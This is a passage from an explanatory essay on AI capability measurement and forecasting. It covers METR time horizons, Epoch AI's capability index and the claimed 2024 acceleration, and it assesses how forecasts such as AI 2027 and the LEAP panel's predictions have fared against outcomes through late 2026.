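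Noise in METR's measurements could account for part of that gap, but the result does not depend on it, because each doubling on any exponential adds as much as all earlier growth. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 likewise added 175 minutes, more than the 114 minutes reached before it. Adding or subtracting a constant does not help, because it leaves the relative sizes of the gains unchanged.

Comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows how much the unit matters. The first three rows of the table use the METR results in Epoch AI's data. The last row is a finding from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, quoted in *General capability*.

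| Unit | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of time horizon | 5.2 | 132 | 25 times as large |
| Doublings of time horizon | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.9 times as large |
| Average score on METR's tasks | 20 points | 34 points | 1.7 times as large |
| Capability estimated from many benchmarks | – | – | Possibly twice as large |

Many people found the step to GPT-5 less impressive than the earlier one. Of these units, only doublings also make it the smaller step, and only slightly. ECI's developers suggested two reasons for the mismatch: the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the final step feel small, and the estimates for early models rest on few scores. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the intervals were never guaranteed to match people's impressions.

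He also has an explanation for the exponential itself. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A child who has not learned the times tables takes many times longer than an adult to work out 7 × 8, and an adult without a mathematics degree might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour. Psychologists find that completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in an AI model's ability will appear as exponential growth in the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human time. That growth would then reflect how human completion times scale with difficulty, rather than anything specific to AI.

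This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the logarithm is the true scale. One could equally say that the adult is many times better than the child at multiplication. But the formula does show that the exponential isn't evidence that the underlying ability is accelerating.

### The acceleration of 2024

Several forecasts depend on the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. On a logarithmic axis or on the ECI, this means a straight line became steeper, so the claim holds only if one unit represents the same amount of progress before and after the bend.

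Epoch AI examined 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the ECI when they came out. The best fit of two joined lines through these records bends on 8 April 2024, rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch AI reports in its headline as a 90% acceleration. METR's time horizons had a similar bend in October 2024, after which they grew 40% faster.

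The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80 to 90% of random resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. The line before the bend is the weak part of the fit because, by the published table, only six of the seventeen record-setters came out before the bend, two of them in the same week, and GPT-4's ECI could be anywhere between 115 and 133. Simulations with steady progress have also shown that the method is prone to detecting speed-ups that did not happen.

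In Epoch AI's later comparison of four measures, the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks accelerated. An index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not. The acceleration remained when Epoch AI spread the gains between record-setting models evenly over the days between them, to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

Some forecasters have been persuaded that progress has sped up because different measures agree. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* checked METR's faster trend against the ECI and found that both measures were rising roughly twice as fast as before. This agreement is much weaker evidence if the two measures share a distortion, as Lewis proposes in his rival explanation.

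The argument about the ECI starts with the many new benchmarks released in 2024, most of which test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which first appeared that year, do best on these tasks. As older benchmarks saturated, the index depended increasingly on the new ones, so it may have switched to measuring a different mix of skills just as those skills began to improve quickly. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones.

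Sharper new benchmarks would inflate the ECI only if the fit underestimated their slopes, because the formula divides by each benchmark's slope. This could happen because Epoch AI's method includes a small penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. Without the penalty, the ratio of new to old slopes rises from 1.5 to about 2. If the second figure is right, and if the new benchmarks alone determine the scores of recent models, recent gains are too large by a factor of 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. Correcting for this would lower the speed-up from 1.85 to about 1.4, so the penalty could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all of it. Lewis thinks the penalty is too mild to matter much. A change in the mix of skills is the more serious possibility, and it is harder to quantify.

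METR's time horizons may not have equal units across the two main sets of tasks behind them. Roughly the easiest quarter of the suite consists of single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest comes from a separate collection of longer software tasks. A longer task should separate models more sharply because it is a chain of actions that must all go right. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a chain of twenty such actions rises from 36% to 54%. Steady progress would then look faster once models had moved from the first set to the second.

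This would also explain why METR's logistic curve, which uses one slope for both sets, predicts too much success on short tasks. It would explain, too, why Opus 4.6's horizon falls when it is credited with succeeding on all the short tasks.

The join between single actions and longer tasks is less convincing as an explanation of the speed-up, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023. On the older suite, the best horizon doubled every 8.4 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and every 4.3 months from then until Opus 4.5. The second figure becomes 5.5 months if the period ends with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, whose horizon is less uncertain. Growth thus became 1.5 to 2 times faster even though all of these horizons lie on the longer side of the join. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the speed-up either, because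 it should have made growth look fast in the first period, when growth was slower.

The other two measures fit both accounts. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so Lewis would expect no bend in it. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have been training for. It also notes that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The mathematics index bends less than the ECI, as Lewis would expect, but the difference is small.

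Lewis says his case is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might be sharper, in which case the formula is correcting for the difference as intended. Older benchmarks might also seem less sharp because most models in the data are recent and get close to the maximum score on them.

AI ability on software tasks like METR's probably did improve faster after early 2024. It is much less certain that general capability did too, because most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Refitting the ECI with only benchmarks older than the models they score would help test this. If the acceleration remained, a change in the mix of benchmarks could not have caused it, though if it disappeared, saturation of the old benchmarks might be the reason.

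The mix of benchmarks already affects capability scores. Anthropic's version of the ECI differs from Epoch AI's. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and multi-step work, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's.

### Defences of the existing units

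Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The size of a slope means nothing by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI adds that other measures people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI points.

This definition is consistent, and one could test impressiveness by asking people to compare pairs of models. The GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 example suggests that the ECI's method would not do well, at least over a wide range. Still, Lewis concedes that people can judge some distances without a unit, such as that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. Such judgments rule out absurd scales, but they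 are too coarse to show whether progress in one year was 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast as in another.

Another defence is that time is a natural unit, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Vaintrob similarly worries less about METR's horizons than about most benchmarks, because the horizons estimate something in the real world.

METR's note on the measure's limitations explains why the unit is less natural than it looks. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate, since an AI that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Some tasks are worth handing over to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though price should be a fair guide to the hours involved. Horizons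 for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, so an hour of horizon in one domain is not equivalent to an hour in another.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure for this reason. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. But prices and employment react late and depend on much besides AI.

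The most hopeful defence comes from the history of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so early thermometers disagreed, and scientists had no true temperature to check them against. Mercury also freezes and alcohol boils, much as benchmarks have floors and ceilings. Scientists improved the instruments and the theory in turns until they had a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. Lewis takes this example from Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* and allows that AI measurement might develop the same way. Experimenters can test an AI as often as they like without tiring it, and they can remove parts of it to see what changes. The relationship between training computation and errors in predicting text is already very regular.

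He doubts that it will happen soon. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave nearly the same temperatures, whereas measures of AI have curves of different shapes. Thermometer makers could also check their instruments against the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI has few such fixed points. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon roughly agree after adjusting for their units. The shortage of fixed points is a bigger obstacle, because two measures built from similar tasks can agree even when both are distorted.

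### Which forecasts depend on the scale

A claim that holds under every order-preserving change of scale does not need equal units. Many useful forecasts pass this test.

| Claim | Does it depend on the scale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | No | It uses only the order |
| By the end of 2028, an AI will complete half of a set of 40-hour tasks | No | It names a threshold and a date |
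| Open models are seven months behind the best closed ones | No | It compares two dates at the same level |
| Progress has stopped | No | A flat line stays flat |
| Progress is slowing, or has sped up | Yes | It compares the sizes of gains |
| The curve has passed its inflection point | Yes | Stretching the scale moves or removes the point |
| AI capability is growing exponentially | Yes | It needs equal units and a true zero |

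Epoch AI's data include an example of the third row. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released in November 2025, had an ECI of 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. Rescaling the ECI doesn't change that lag of nearly seven months. By contrast, *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the ECI to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped with Claude Mythos Preview. Converting such a jump into months requires extending the earlier trend upwards, and the result depends on which scale is used to draw that trend as a straight line.

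Ge and colleagues proposed a plateau with a ceiling of about 200 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025. The ceiling is a threshold, so Opus 4.6's result could refute it on any scale. The inflection point exists only when capability is measured in minutes, because the same logistic curve measured in doublings slows from the start.

"Time horizons double every four months" is a safe statement about task length, because minutes have equal units and a true zero. It is unsafe to restate this as capability doubling every four months.

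Forecasting when models will reach a threshold still requires choosing a scale on which to extend the trend as a straight line. On the older suite, the best horizon rose from o3's 91 minutes in April 2025 to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August. That trend reaches eight hours in November 2027 if extended in minutes, or in July 2026 if extended in doublings. By METR's standard method, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, earlier than both forecasts but much closer to the one based on doublings. Forecasters can therefore choose between scales by how well each has predicted such dates, without knowing whether either has equal units of capability.

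## How forecasters have handled the uncertainty

The data are not enough to tell which curve AI is on, but people planning for AI still want dates, and several groups publish them. Their methods differ mainly in what they assume about the curve and in how they get from test results to claims about real work. Enough of their forecasts have come due to check how accurate they were.

### A required horizon and an accelerating curve

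The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes explicit curves. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year but their medians were somewhat later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can peak in 2027 and still have most of its probability after that.

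The group's later model forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally based this forecast on METR's time horizon. Its inputs are the current horizon, the doubling time, the horizon an automated coder would require, and the rate at which the doubling time shrinks or grows.

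In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the shape of the curve. The best 80% horizon that spring was 3.1 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. At 4.25 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a year of work in 40 months, in July 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it would take 27 months, until June 2028. The second date happens to match Kokotajlo's median, though his full model has many more inputs. Requiring three years of work instead of one would add seven months on the first curve and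 less than three on the second.

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, objected to the original *AI 2027* model that its accelerating curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the result. The arithmetic bears out the second part. With doublings that shorten by 10% each time, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time, or 42.5 months here, wherever it starts. An AI with a horizon of 3 seconds would reach 2,000 hours in 38 months, only 11 months later than one that starts at 3.1 hours. Today's horizon, the one input that METR has actually measured, hardly affects the date.

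METR made a related criticism of the newer model in January 2026. There is little data on the parameter that sets how much harder or easier each doubling gets, but changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The *AI 2027* team's defence was that doublings had already shortened to about four months in 2024 and 2025, that they might shorten further, and that AI would speed up research before it could fully replace programmers. Another argument, which METR considers a good one, starts from the end point. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially to get there. But this doesn't show that the faster growth has begun, or how much faster it will be.

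Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a more specific reason in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Splitting a one-hour debugging job among several people would be nearly impossible because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project can be divided fairly well. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any length, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

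### Mixing two curves by weight

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can give each a weight. If A(t) is the chance of reaching the milestone by date t on the accelerating curve, B(t) is the same chance on the plain exponential, and w is the weight on acceleration, the combined chance is

P(t) = w · A(t) + (1 − w) · B(t)

The two curves above reach a one-year horizon in June 2028 and July 2029. We can suppose that each date is the center of a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight months.

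| Weight on the accelerating curve | Median date | Chance by the end of 2027 | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | July 2029 | 1% | 19% |
| 25% | May 2029 | 7% | 34% |
| 50% | January 2029 | 12% | 49% |
| 75% | September 2028 | 18% | 63% |
| 100% | June 2028 | 23% | 78% |

Moving the weight from 25% to 75% brings the median forward by only eight months, but it raises the chance of a very early arrival from 7% to 18%. Two forecasters with similar medians can therefore disagree a lot about the chance of arrival next year. For someone deciding how urgently to prepare, that chance may matter more than the median.

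Adding a plateau has a different effect. If the forecaster gives 20% to a ceiling below 2,000 hours and splits the rest equally between the two rising curves, the median moves from January to April 2029. With 40% on the plateau, it moves to November 2029. With 50% or more, there is no median date, because there is at least an even chance that the milestone is never reached. Averaging the dates from the different curves would hide this, because the plateau has no date to include in the average.

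The weights are mostly judgement, because all the curves in Moss's comparison fitted METR's data about equally well.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about how sharply the curve bends. They added two other ways to estimate the date and combined all three using weights.

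The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. In symbols, with U for today's uplift, U* for the uplift an automated coder would provide and T for the doubling time,

months to go = T · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 · log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table changes one of his estimates at a time.

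| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the group's full model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The required uplift is the hardest number to justify, but it matters little here, which is an improvement on using horizons. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and the evidence on that is poor. The 1.04 is the low end of the range found in a METR study, which went up to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

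The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift was 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

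The group fitted an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's annualised revenue against the ECI. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about tenfold a year at the current pace. The group expected growth to slow, so it used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure and reflects real work that customers pay for, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for serving customers.

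All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and all three rely on the same underlying model of AI progress. The group says it tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. Two of the forecasters then made their personal forecasts less confident or later than the model's. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for things the model might have missed.

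### Forecasts that leave the curve open

METR stands by the slope of its trend and by its original estimate that horizons would reach a month of work in about 2030 if the long-run trend continued. But it lists reasons not to read too much into the trend, and it is much more reluctant to say what longer horizons would mean. All of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long jobs require working with other people. METR also cannot tell from its data whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project without any feedback or only with a manager's usual feedback, because none of its tasks include human feedback along the way.

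This avoids a false claim about real work but leaves readers to convert horizons into a research speed-up. METR says that would require measuring how long people spend instructing AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing the rest themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions). Each forecaster may use any curve or none, and the institute reports medians. Separate questions cover benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, so nobody has to infer one from another. But a median can hide the reasoning behind it. A median horizon of 3 hours could come from a group that agrees on slow growth, or from one in which some expect a plateau and others expect explosive growth.

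Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, also lets its forecasters choose which curve to assume. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, so the question can be settled, but the answer depends on those particular tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, gives a range of possibilities from a plateau to rapid acceleration. This range is a fair summary of what the curves allow, but it is so wide that it can hardly turn out to be wrong, and a reader who needs a date still has to decide how likely each possibility is.

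### How the forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table combines some of Todd's cases with others from the forecasters' own reviews.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | LEAP's median expert | 14% | At least 33% |
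| Best 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP's median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Best 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours | 12 hours in February |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
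| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Respondents to a survey | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Sources differ on the LiveCodeBench Pro result. Todd puts it at 53% by the end of 2025, but even the lower figure of 33% is more than twice the forecast. The horizon forecast has not strictly failed, because the best horizon is 3.1 hours, still below the forecast's 3.4. It would come true only if the best horizon rose by no more than 10% in the last eight months of the year, after doubling about every four months until then.

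Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put the middle 60% of outcomes between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Cotra changed her guess to more than 100. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 to December gives about 75 hours with a four-month doubling time and about 145 with METR's 89-day doubling time. Both are well beyond what METR's task suite can reliably measure.

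Forecasters have made similar underestimates before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 settled questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Language models did better than forecasters expected on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and superforecasters underestimated them most.

On one question, when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark at predicting events, superforecasters gave an earlier median date than experts or the public. Good Judgment's post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists the panel's medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. FRI has since announced that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which, even if correct, would not yet mean that AI had beaten the benchmark. In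 *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but a fixed human baseline does get harder to interpret each year.

The clearest record of expecting too much comes from forecasters who graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 13 percentage points in a few months, but the actual increase was 2.5 points. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the overall grade to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%.

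The scenario starts in April 2025 and goes from automated coding to superintelligence between about month 21 and month 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from about month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a grade of 75%, with a median of 84%. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objects that the 65% grade mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, a measure of real use, had since exceeded the forecast. According to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion by September 2026, while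 the scenario predicted $38 billion for the leading company.

Company leaders also usually predicted events too early, though Todd thinks only by a little. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved from 2027 to 2028, which is only weak evidence that its forecasters had expected too much. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening in every coming year, each year without it moves their median one year later, even though nothing has surprised them.

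### Wrong curve, wrong scale or wrong step to real work

One cause of the errors was uncertainty about the growth curve, which Todd blames for several of his low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster growth continued. Cotra made a similar compromise. This was reasonable at the time, and one bad outcome doesn't show otherwise. But the forecasters who did this all missed in the same direction for the same reason, so counting their misses as separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against them.

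Todd also made the mistake of extrapolating low scores in percentage points. After a benchmark score rose from 2% to 4%, Todd's instinct was to expect about two more points next time, but the same gain in ability adds far more points in the middle of a logistic curve than near the bottom. This method will make almost any forecast too slow when scores are low. It probably explains much of the error on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores started low.

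The scale does not explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Scores moved 19% of the predicted distance in percentage points and 16% in log odds. The curve also does not explain every case in which *AI 2027* looked too fast. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that actually had the scenario's timing, so part of the apparent failure came from the error in the graph.

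The step from tests to real work is the least settled of the three. In mathematics, the gap can be smaller than people expect. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though mathematicians have not finished checking the proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original work.

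AI's time horizon seems to vary with the kind of software task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecasting error. Its author had expected AI's 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now puts the ratio at about 20. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the author thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's, with no sign that the gap is growing quickly.

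Naam finds a much larger gap. In his comparison, benchmark horizons are 33 to 41 times those on real work at OpenAI and Google, and the gap is widening. At a doubling time of 4.25 months, a constant factor of two or three delays a forecast by four to seven months. A factor of 33 to 41 delays it by 21 to 23 months, and a widening gap delays it further. This disagreement is larger than the one between the two curves in the worked example. It may come partly from different measures, since Naam emphasises 80% success and the Redwood author gives a rough judgement at 50%. If OpenAI or Google ran METR's method on a random sample of its own finished projects, the results would narrow the range more than refitting METR's existing results would.

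### The revision of November 2026

In August, the AI Futures Project had felt more confident because its methods agreed. Within three months, it had changed its forecast considerably in response to METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, mostly because of AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. By this measure, progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

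The miss is awkward because of an earlier revision. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the group's original model in December 2025, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to help less with research before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, the group moved that expectation in the wrong direction, at least for Anthropic.

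The update's unanimous forecast is now that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update's new methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the speed-up reported by staff gives the latest date, while a straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027.

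The February date comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a standard way to update a model, but the futures kept here are the extreme few per cent from a model that had just failed to predict the present, so they may be a poor guide to the next year. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later.

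The 1.7 figure also depends on the scale, because METR measured progress through well-specified tests. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the redacted report "is missing too much", and notes that METR's access to companies depends on the companies' cooperation.

The AI blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised than most. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that forecasters who changed their minds only in November had been slow to use what the companies were already reporting. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks some people have since overcorrected. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though unless there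 is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
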